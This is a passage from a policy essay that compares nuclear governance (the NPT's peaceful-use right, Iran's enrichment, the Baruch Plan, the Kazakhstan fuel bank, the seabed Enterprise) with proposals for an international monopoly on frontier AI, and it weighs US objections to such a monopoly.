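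In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed a stricter limit. Suppliers would stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. Countries that renounced both activities would get reliable access to reactor fuel. Ford told the 2005 conference that more than 170 parties had already decided they did not need enrichment or reprocessing plants.

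Many governments would not promise to give up the right to make nuclear fuel. Sokolski lists Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan, Argentina and Iran among them. Most of these countries had no enrichment plant, and Australia and Canada were close American allies that could expect a secure supply of fuel. The countries without a plant evidently valued the option to build one later.

In 2008 the suppliers also made an exception to allow nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Members of the treaty resented this exception, which let India keep its weapons and still obtain much of the civil trade that other countries had given up weapons to secure.

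The UN Security Council has restricted the right more directly, through sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran that limited nuclear activities as well as trade. It imposed them after the IAEA's board found that these countries had broken their inspection agreements. Goodman points out that the Council's powers are older than the NPT, which did not reduce them.

Iran's case shows how the restrictions accumulate. An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the IAEA confirmed undeclared work the following year, and its board found Iran in breach in 2005. The Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent, and the Council's earlier sanctions ended. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent. The Council's sanctions returned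 in September 2025, although Iran, Russia and China deny that they are valid.

By 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to IAEA figures Pandey cites. A plant at that stage has only about four of the example's 1,000 atoms left to remove. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, so Iran's stock, if enriched further, was enough for about ten.

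### Goodman, Sokolski and Iran

Goodman argues that Article IV gives no specific right to enrichment, but that the treaty generally permits enrichment for peaceful purposes under inspection. A state that hides nuclear work loses the presumption that its programme is peaceful. Other countries may refuse to sell it the technology in any case. Goodman considers most arguments about the right "both bitter and pointless", and would rather governments spent their time on practical assistance.

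Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, and Sharon Squassoni took the other side in an August 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel", which Goodman cites. Goodman agrees that the treaty doesn't guarantee this right, but they disagree over whether it forbids making fuel. In *Can the NPT keep nuclear weapons from spreading?*, written in May 2026, Sokolski calls on governments to interpret the treaty from now on as prohibiting states without nuclear weapons from making fuel. He argues that fuel-making brought Iran, Iraq and North Korea to the point of making a weapon, or past it.

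His argument depends on what inspectors can detect. The treaty protects peaceful activities, and inspections are supposed to give warning before anyone turns civil material into a bomb. At a large fuel plant, he argues, small measurement errors can add up to many bombs' worth of material a year. On his reading, an activity does not count as peaceful under the treaty if inspectors could not detect a diversion in time.

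This is a good reason to restrict enrichment, but it is a doubtful reading of the treaty, because the treaty's main sponsors said in 1968 that enrichment was allowed. Later practice also counts against this reading. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons, all enrich uranium under inspection. In 2010 the parties to the treaty agreed to respect each country's fuel-cycle policies. Ford prefers a reading close to Sokolski's but concedes that the text also allows the opposite one.

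Iran claims a much broader right than Goodman allows. In April 2026, Iran's Mission to the UN in Vienna asserted an inalienable right to a "full national nuclear fuel cycle" in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026). It described any measure that hampers this right, even partly, as a material breach of the treaty. It wanted the conference to declare that concerns about proliferation must not restrict the right in any way.

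The drafting record contradicts Iran's position. The negotiators rejected both an "absolute right" and proposals for guaranteed supplies, and they made the right conditional on compliance with Articles I and II. The Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, made a more careful claim in their own paper for the conference. They asserted each state's sovereign right to define its fuel-cycle policies, but in accordance with its "rights and obligations under the Treaty".

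Goodman's reading is the best of the three because only it fits both the explanations given in 1968 and the amendments that failed. It gives a government that wants to enrich uranium a defence against the claim that enrichment alone breaks the treaty, but it does not help that government buy a centrifuge.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Some governments called on Iran to meet its inspection obligations. According to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*, others pointed out that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a state without nuclear weapons.

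In his opening remarks, *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference* (2026), the American delegate, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw, credited the treaty with enabling cooperation on peaceful uses of nuclear technology. His criticism was mostly of China's nuclear build-up. According to Sokolski, Yeaw also told the conference that there is no "inalienable right" to enrich uranium and called such rights "imaginary".

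That was blunter than earlier American statements. In 2005 Ford had said that the treaty does not address whether compliant states may develop the full fuel cycle. Two years later the US Department of Energy wrote that all signatories kept the right to pursue enrichment for peaceful purposes. When Congress asked the State Department which view was official, the department avoided the question. Even Yeaw, in Sokolski's account, denied a right to enrich without claiming that the treaty prohibits enrichment.

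According to Pandey, Iran's working paper of 19 March described peaceful use as a fundamental objective that states must uphold "without any condition or discrimination", and extended the right to enrichment and reprocessing. The paper relied on final documents from earlier review conferences.

Fifty-eight years after the treaty opened for signature, its members still disagree about what the right includes. The 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association attributed the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States apparently insisted on including (*States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each failed over a single regional issue (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Six months after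 the 2026 conference, governments were still divided over peaceful uses, among other matters (Khotcholava, *The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

### What the promise delivered

The promise of help has had some effect. Goodman reports that the IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. Much of this increase reflects inflation, population growth and a larger membership, but he puts the rise at about 50 per cent more than these would explain. The assistance includes radiotherapy for cancer patients and the release of sterilised insects to control pests.

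Still, $156 million is a small sum to divide among well over a hundred countries, and a single large power reactor costs billions. Most nuclear cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. The United States has 25 such agreements covering 49 countries, according to Maletta and colleagues.

The number of countries with nuclear power has grown from six in 1968 to over thirty, by Goodman's count. The treaty accounts for only part of this growth, since India and Pakistan built reactors without joining it. It probably made suppliers more willing to sell, and Goodman notes that donors gave extra money for projects in member states. Bangladesh, whose prime minister asked for AI technology transfer in September 2026, has bought its first nuclear power plant from Russia.

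Goodman sees little evidence that export controls have infringed developing countries' rights. His figures support him on reactors and medicine, where access has clearly spread. They are less relevant to enrichment, which suppliers deliberately kept scarce, so a country could benefit greatly from the treaty and still have to buy its reactor fuel from other countries.

### The peaceful right in the 2017 ban treaty

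In 2017 a group of mostly developing countries negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is stricter than the NPT and bans the weapons for every state that joins. These governments wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but they copied the NPT's wording about the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy into the preamble. They left out the phrase requiring that the right be exercised in conformity with Articles I and II of the NPT.

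In June 2022 a campaign group called the Manhattan Project for a Nuclear-Free World asked the treaty's members to delete the passage, arguing that nobody could eliminate nuclear weapons while commercial production of enriched uranium and plutonium continued. Futter and Samuel argue in *Accommodating Nutopia* (2023) that without the passage many developing countries would have refused to sign, and the treaty might not have gathered the fifty members it needed to take effect.

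Their explanation is plausible, because opponents of nuclear weapons gave up little by accepting the passage, and it mattered a great deal to countries that hoped to build reactors. It suggests that a government can sincerely fear a technology's military use and still refuse to give up its civil use. The leaders who signed the September Call for Control of Frontier AI Models may feel the same way about AI.

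### Whether the comparison with AI holds

An AI treaty modelled on the NPT would ban particular weapons, such as pathogens designed with AI, and let states develop civil AI under inspection. An oversight body could administer the treaty, and every state would keep its right to develop frontier AI. An international monopoly would prohibit frontier training by states for any purpose, so a state could not defend its programme by proving that it was peaceful.

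Most countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they did not have and kept the civil industry they wanted, so their consent is weak evidence that they would give up an industry. Supporters of a monopoly can answer that AI has no equivalent of the NPT's distinction between reactors and bombs, because a general-purpose model that can design a vaccine may also be able to help design a pathogen.

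The NPT covers one civil technology that could not be separated from the weapon, the peaceful nuclear explosive. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and mines with nuclear explosions. Any device for doing so would also be a bomb, so the treaty denies such devices to states without nuclear weapons. Article V instead promises these states the benefits of such explosions, through an international body and at a low price that excludes the cost of research. A Polish negotiator argued in 1968 that this took away nobody's right and only settled the procedure, but Brazil and India disagreed.

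Article V is the best precedent in the treaty for an AI monopoly, because states gave up nuclear explosives in return for a promise that others would provide their peaceful benefits. The promised service turned out to be worthless because conventional explosives were cheaper and left no radioactive debris. By 1995 the IAEA had not received a single request for it, so the suppliers never had to keep their promise, and the countries that had given up the technology lost nothing by it. If frontier AI is as valuable as its developers expect, it would matter far more whether suppliers kept a similar promise.

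Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium than running a reactor. Both training and enrichment use scarce equipment to make a product that others can use, and both can serve civil and military ends. Running a purchased model is more like running a reactor on purchased fuel. Belfield's proposed limits on chip exports, which he calls an NPT for AI, would work much like nuclear suppliers' controls on centrifuges.

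Supporters of a monopoly can find some support in the history of enrichment. Most countries have never enriched uranium, many of them run reactors successfully, and the United Arab Emirates gave up the option in a binding agreement. But enrichment is a small and often unprofitable part of the nuclear industry, and a country that buys fuel can choose among several suppliers and store enough for years. Under a monopoly, there would be only one supplier of frontier AI. If engineers also learn the most by training frontier models, a country would lose much more by giving up training than by giving up enrichment.

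Inspectors would also find AI harder to measure. They can test a sample of uranium to learn whether it was enriched to 4 or 60 per cent. No such test separates harmless models from dangerous ones, and the compute used in training is only a rough guide. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, which is why MAGIC would lower its limit over time. The NPT faced a similar problem when centrifuges made enrichment cheaper than its drafters had assumed it would be.

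The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while everyone else gives them up, and Iran calls the resulting order "nuclear apartheid". A true monopoly on frontier AI would avoid the most obvious unfairness by closing American and Chinese programmes as well as everyone else's. But it would not give the strongest states the incentive they had to sponsor the NPT, which let them keep their weapons. A design that gave the United States most of the votes, as Forethought's does, would bring back some of the inequality.

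A government negotiating over frontier AI would have good reason to ask for more than Article IV gives. The NPT's members agreed on "the fullest possible exchange" without listing what suppliers must provide, and suppliers then decided what was possible. Italy and Spain had tried to name the materials and technologies in advance. An AI treaty could specify which models members receive, how much compute they get, and what happens if the monopolist refuses to provide them.

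## Earlier attempts to place a technology under one international body

Under the NPT, countries kept their own nuclear industries and inspectors monitored them. In 1946, before the treaty existed, the United States had proposed an international body that would own or run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, which is much closer to an international monopoly on frontier AI. Governments later considered pooling the production of nuclear fuel and the mining of the deep seabed.

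### The Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. Its consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did most of the work and in March finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

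The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the consultants expected national rivalries to undermine any system of policing, and they expected endless disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable. The report therefore recommended an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run the plants that made bomb material, and do its own research on explosives. States could still do peaceful research and run power stations with the Authority's licence and fuel. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

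The fuel for national power stations was supposed to be "denatured", meaning mixed with other isotopes so that it could not explode. People believed at the time that this was technically possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that it is not. The part of the industry left to states therefore depended partly on a scientific mistake. An AI treaty could depend on a similar mistake if models below its compute limit turned out to be dangerous.

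President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch first rewrote it to leave most mining and refining to private companies and to have the Authority own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security". Only the Authority would have the right to study atomic explosives, because it had to know more than anyone who might try to cheat.

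In a speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that violations are easier to spot when only one body may lawfully do the dangerous work. Emery-Xu and colleagues later made the same argument about AI. Baruch also anticipated the sovereignty objection, dismissing "narrow sovereignty, which is today's phrase for yesterday's isolation".

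### Why the bombs came last

Baruch wanted the plan to take effect in stages. States would agree on a charter for the Authority, which would then survey the world's uranium and thorium and gradually take over dangerous activities. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of the ones it had and handed over its knowledge of how to make them. Baruch gave no date for this.

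Zaidi and Dafoe describe this order as a hidden American veto, because the United States would learn where the Soviet Union's uranium was and could then abandon the process having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both at once.

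Putting disarmament first would have shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the agreement. Several critics, including Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought this fight was pointless, because if a great power was caught making bombs, the treaty would collapse and the others could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that ending the veto on punishment was essential, which made it hard for him to compromise.

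The veto meant more to the Soviet Union, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be American in practice. The voting shares in Forethought's design for AI would invite the same complaint.

### Gromyko's objections

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal on 19 June. States would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy existing stocks within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish offenders under its own laws. The Security Council would oversee the arrangement, with the veto intact.

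He argued against the American plan in February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947). He called the plan "one-sided" and said it came from a desire to give one country a monopoly of atomic energy. He also objected that it postponed the ban on atomic weapons indefinitely, until a huge system of controls was in place. Governments had already agreed not to use poison gas or germ warfare, so he saw no reason they could not ban the bomb promptly and work out the controls afterwards.

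The comparison with gas was weak, because the 1925 agreement banned only the use of gas, and many countries kept stockpiles in case an enemy broke the rule. His complaint about timing was much stronger. The United States would be the only country with the bomb until the stages were complete, and it would have a large say in how long they took.

In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that an authority owning and managing plants inside a country would interfere in that country's economic life, and he called state sovereignty one of the foundations of the UN. The objection probably mattered more to the Soviet government, which planned its whole economy, than to most others, since the Authority would have taken decisions about energy and industry away from the planners.

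In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union had continued their bomb programmes during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The IAEA, created in 1957, was much weaker than the body originally proposed and used partial measures instead of international ownership.

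### What the failure shows about a monopoly

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to AI, suggests that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That may be true, but the Baruch Plan is weak evidence for it, because the plan faced many other obstacles.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. By August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. Many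 American officials wanted to keep the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and expected their lead to last for years. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result.

They also warn that this is a single case and a different shock might have produced a different outcome. They suggest that agreement might have been possible with, among other changes, rough military parity between the two powers, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. AI looks more promising in this respect. If Finke is right that the United States leads China by about seven months, neither country has an advantage close to the American nuclear monopoly of 1946.

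Most of the other differences make AI harder to control. Private companies do most AI development, and the technology was already in use around the world before anyone proposed to pool it. Its dangers are also harder to picture, whereas the diplomats of 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country has enough to retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which a more capable AI system would stop being worth having.

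Two of the obstacles from 1946 would affect any international monopoly. One country has to stop first, or hand over its chips and models first, and each possible order favours one side. Monitoring that is thorough enough to reassure a rival may also show that rival what to steal or bomb. Negotiators could reduce both problems by agreeing on small, simultaneous steps, but it is hard for a country to give up its most advanced model gradually.

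The episode also offers supporters some encouragement. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the only country with the bomb had officially proposed handing the technology to an international owner, which few people would have predicted in 1944. Support for international ownership proved shallow, however, and some of it later turned into support for force. In 1949 the American military writer George Fielding Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would attack Soviet atomic facilities with atomic bombs unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. An authority created under that threat would have failed Krasner's test of consent.

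### Pooling the production of nuclear fuel

Later proposals covered much less of the nuclear industry. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, suggested that countries should enrich uranium and separate plutonium only in plants under multinational control.

In 2004 President Bush offered a reliable supply of nuclear fuel to countries that renounced making it. Existing producers would keep their plants, so the offer did not pool fuel production. Bush presented it as closing a "loophole" in the NPT, and Sokolski notes that he also wanted these countries to accept more intrusive inspections. According to Goodman, some governments suspected that the offer was meant to deprive them of their right to fuel technology. The suspicion was reasonable, since they had to renounce that technology to get the fuel.

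ElBaradei had meanwhile asked a group of experts led by the Swiss nuclear engineer Bruno Pellaud to study the alternatives. Their February 2005 report set out five approaches. The mildest was to strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts. The IAEA could also guarantee supplies, perhaps by running a fuel bank. Countries could voluntarily turn national plants into multinational ones, or build new plants together. If nuclear power grew quickly, countries might eventually put much more of the fuel industry under multinational arrangements.

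The experts had working examples, such as Urenco, a company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had enriched uranium together since the 1970s. But they recognised that a rule confining fuel-making to multinational plants would change the scope of Article IV of the NPT, so they recommended voluntary arrangements instead.

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement remained wary even of these. They feared a second division of the world, between countries that made nuclear fuel and countries that had to buy it, in addition to the one between countries with and without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that suppliers would keep politics out of their decisions. Iran often cited its experience with Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. In the 1970s Iran had lent $1 billion towards the plant and acquired a right to a tenth of the output, but after the revolution of 1979 it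 never received any enriched uranium. The new Iranian government had itself cancelled much of the nuclear programme, so it was partly to blame. Still, the case showed that a share in a foreign plant may be worth little after a political quarrel.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel. The investor Warren Buffett supplied the money, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States gave almost $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million.

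Raising the money was easier than winning political approval. In June 2009 developing countries on the IAEA's board declined to let the agency prepare detailed plans for the bank. They wanted assurance that the scheme would not discourage countries from making their own fuel. The board approved the bank in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. Its sponsors had first agreed to terms that left every country's rights untouched, so a country may buy from the bank and still build an enrichment plant.

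The sponsors had little choice but to let customers keep the right to enrich. The IAEA cannot take away a right that the NPT recognises, and a bank that required customers to renounce enrichment would have looked like a repeat of Bush's offer. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa abstained even on the version without that requirement.

The bank is at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. The French company Orano and Kazakhstan's national uranium company supplied its uranium in two deliveries in late 2019. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for the core of one large reactor, which could supply a big city with electricity for about three years. The $150 million was meant to pay for the uranium and at least twenty years of operation.

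A country can buy from the bank only if political causes have interrupted its supply and it cannot find fuel on the market. It must also have its nuclear material under full IAEA inspection, with no unresolved breach before the agency's board, and it must pay the market price in advance. The bank supplies uranium but not finished fuel rods, so the country still needs a company willing to make them. No country is known to have used the bank.

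There is little sign that the fuel bank has persuaded any country to give up enrichment. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, before the board had approved the bank. The bank may still be useful as insurance even if it is never used, and the ordinary fuel market has so far worked well enough that few countries have needed such a backup.

An AI monopoly would be the only supplier at the frontier, so it would need a much stronger guarantee, and a reserve would be harder to keep. Low-enriched uranium stored in 2019 is still good reactor fuel, but the best AI model of 2019 would be almost useless today. A government that the monopolist cut off could keep running its last copy, but that copy would fall further behind with every release.

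The idea of multinational plants has survived too. Goodman cites a 2025 proposal for an enrichment consortium in the Persian Gulf as a way to settle the dispute over Iran. When American and Iranian negotiators discussed a consortium that spring, Iran would consider one only if enrichment took place on Iranian soil. As Baruch had warned, the host country may be able to seize a shared plant, so the consortium's value to each side depended largely on where the plant would be.

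### The Enterprise

Poorer countries took the opposite side in the debate over the deep seabed. Potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt cover large areas of the Pacific floor, four to six kilometres down. In the 1960s a few American, European and Japanese companies seemed close to being able to collect them. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to all humanity. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 with no votes against.

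Developing countries wanted an international body, the Enterprise, to mine the seabed and share the proceeds. Many of them at first wanted it to have a monopoly on seabed mining, working alone or with partners it chose. They expected that if anyone could mine, the companies with ships and money would take the best sites. Countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zambia and Zaire, also wanted a body that could limit production and protect prices.

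The industrial countries preferred an office that would only issue licences. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, helped broker a compromise in 1976. Under it, each applicant would propose two sites of similar value, and the international authority would keep one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governments adopted in April 1982, included this system. It also required a mining company to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market, a duty that would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Governments had to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The technology clause is among the clearest examples of what the New International Economic Order had demanded, because it turned a request for technology into a legal duty.

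The vote was 130 to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Britain and West Germany abstained and later refused to sign. President Reagan objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on production and how little influence the United States would have over decisions. He also objected to a clause that would have let other countries change the mining rules later without American consent. MAGIC's power to lower its compute limit over time could provoke the same objection.

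By the early 1990s, almost all the countries that had ratified the convention were developing countries, and they could not pay for the new institutions. Metal prices were low, and commercial mining looked decades away. Governments therefore negotiated a second agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994. It removed the compulsory sale of technology and the duty to finance the Enterprise's first mine. The Enterprise would have to start with joint ventures and obtain its technology on the market. If it could not obtain the technology that way, the authority could ask companies and their governments to help.

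Most industrial countries then joined. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the US Senate has never voted on the convention. Nobody, including the Enterprise, has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law. Days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit to mine in the Pacific without the international authority's approval. In January 2026 the US ocean agency finished new rules that let a company apply for exploration and mining rights together. The United States holds that mining the international seabed is a freedom of the high seas, which a country keeps unless it agrees to give it up. China and many other parties to the convention reject this view.

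The Metals Company had been exploring part of the same area, at a site reserved for developing countries, under an international contract that Nauru sponsored. Nauru had no mining technology of its own, so it worked with a foreign company that did. The reserved site gave this small country something to bargain with, but not the ability to mine by itself.

The seabed case is good evidence that poorer states may favour pooling when they lack the technology and expect others to take everything. Governments that have asked for a share in AI might support a monopoly for the same reason. But poorer states had much less to lose at sea. The nodules were outside every country's territory, so the Enterprise would not have closed any mines at home. An AI monopoly would limit what every country, including those that hope to develop frontier AI later, may do on its own land.

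The case is more discouraging about what a technology's owners will concede. Companies resisted a requirement to sell equipment for an industry that did not yet exist, and their governments refused to join until the other parties dropped the requirement. Frontier AI already earns its owners large revenues, so they would probably resist harder.

### Whether major powers give up weapons they cannot replace

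Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers had accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If this is a general rule, it counts heavily against any AI agreement that binds the United States and China.

The paper discusses three apparent exceptions. The major powers renounced biological weapons in 1972, but nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit when missiles on the ground could already deliver warheads to their targets, and it restricted deployment rather than development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that did not work well, and the United States withdrew once they began to look practical.

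Other treaties test the rule as well.

| Treaty | What major powers gave up or limited | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The number, size and guns of their battleships | A smaller battle fleet, cruisers, submarines and early aircraft carriers |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and longer-range missiles |
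| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional explosives and, for some, nuclear weapons |

The Washington treaty is the best counterexample because it limited the development of a decisive weapon. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and nothing else could clearly replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy still agreed to fixed limits on their fleets, stopped most new construction for ten years and capped new ships at 35,000 tons. The United States cancelled ships that might have given it the strongest navy in the world.

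The Washington Naval Treaty is only a partial exception, because each navy kept a large battle fleet, so no country had to give up battleships, and because the treaty had no inspectors. Navies also put their effort into cruisers and other ships that the treaty restricted less. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty is a better precedent for capping every country's AI than for a monopoly that closes national programmes.

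The 1987 missile treaty fits the rule about substitutes, but it weakens the related claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out in smaller countries. The two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in total, each while the other watched, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country for thirteen years. Inspectors have also verified the destruction of the American and Russian chemical weapons stockpiles. Great powers will accept a good deal of inspection when they have decided they can do without the weapon.

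South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs around 1990 with nothing to replace them, but it was a regional power, and the threats that had led it to build the bombs were fading.

These cases are consistent with the rule that no major power has entirely given up a decisive weapon it could not replace. The evidence for the rule is limited, however, because very few technologies fit that description, and nuclear weapons account for much of it. The reasoning may also be circular, because once a country has abandoned a weapon, historians can nearly always find a substitute for it or conclude that it was not so useful.

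Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the finding to limits that leave development to individual states, and they treat a monopoly as a separate option. A monopoly might avoid the problem if its members could rely on the shared systems for their defence, because those systems would then be the substitute. The Baruch Plan offered no such substitute. The Soviet Union would have had to trust the Authority to prevent anyone from having the bomb, at a time when the United States still had it.

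## The objections of the United States and China

An international monopoly could not start without the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier AI. When both governments set out their positions at the UN in September 2026, they were responding to weaker ideas, such as mandatory testing of models and a UN framework for managing risks, and nobody had proposed a monopoly to them. The United States rejected international control, while China welcomed governance through the UN. Neither government offered to let an outside body decide what its country's laboratories may train.

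### Three American arguments

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejects any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). By "globalist" he generally means people and institutions he thinks put international interests ahead of American ones. He said that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle its growth. He also said the United States would keep leading the world in AI while the Justice Department watched it closely.

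The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. He also argued that rapid progress at the frontier is no reason to pause, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Chinese report of the meeting, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. A year earlier he had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. That earlier objection applies more directly to a monopoly than anything in the 2026 statements.

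American officials made three arguments, about growth, rivalry with China and foreign authority. Supporters of a monopoly would need a different answer to each.

The argument about growth depends on how dangerous AI is. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump had recently called the threat to human survival a "hoax". If he is right, any delay for safety's sake sacrifices growth for no benefit, but if he is wrong, a disaster could reduce growth far more than a slower developer would. The same dispute would arise if the American government were the only regulator, so it has little to do with sovereignty.

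The United States would lose more than most countries from a monopoly on frontier AI, because so much of the industry's revenue goes to American companies. The world economy might suffer little if the monopolist sold its systems cheaply everywhere, although without competitors it would have less reason to cut prices or improve its systems. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, argued in June that companies, not governments, had built American frontier AI. To join a monopoly, the American government would have to shut down those companies' frontier work or buy it from them.

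Landau also predicted that "no state-directed rival" could keep pace with the United States and partners that free their private sectors in the same way. An oversight body that bound American companies more tightly than Chinese ones would threaten the American lead. A monopoly that actually closed both countries' programmes would not let China overtake the United States. An official who mainly fears falling behind would therefore want to know whether China could cheat, while one who wants to stay ahead would refuse even if cheating were impossible. If Finke's estimate of a seven-month American lead is right, the United States would give up more than China even if both made identical promises.

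The objection to foreign authority would remain even if a monopoly brought faster growth and China could not cheat. Of the three objections, only this one concerns sovereignty in Krasner's sense of freedom from outside control. Trump objects to foreigners having power over American AI companies, not to government power over AI companies as such. Roytburg reports his boast that the administration already had criminal and regulatory power over them, and the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

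If the United States joined the monopoly by treaty, two thirds of the Senate would have to approve. That would be consent to the treaty itself but not to what the institution might decide afterwards, which was also one of Reagan's worries about the seabed convention. The American voting majority in Forethought's design would meet that concern, but would give every other member reason to complain of foreign authority.

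### Innovation sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the Trump administration's under secretary of state for economic growth, criticised the belief that a country should build and control every layer of AI technology within its borders. He was speaking on 25 June 2026 at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. He said a country has "innovation sovereignty" if it can contribute to future breakthroughs. Trusted partners would specialise, cooperate and compete at the frontier, according to IANS, and more than 20 countries support the related American declaration on AI.

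Helberg's economic reasoning is sensible, since even the United States needs Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its most advanced AI chips. But his definition does not address what happens when one partner withholds its share. A country that helps to make a breakthrough can still lose access to the result. That same month, American government action took two leading American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

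Helberg's definition would not by itself rule out a monopoly, since Dutch or Indian engineers could contribute to breakthroughs at an international developer, perhaps more than they could at home. But a monopoly conflicts with the other part of his account, which relies on private entrepreneurs and competition. Innovation sovereignty is therefore mainly an argument for open markets among friendly countries. It does little to justify a country without frontier AI building its own, since Helberg was urging such countries to specialise.

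### Why China prefers the United Nations

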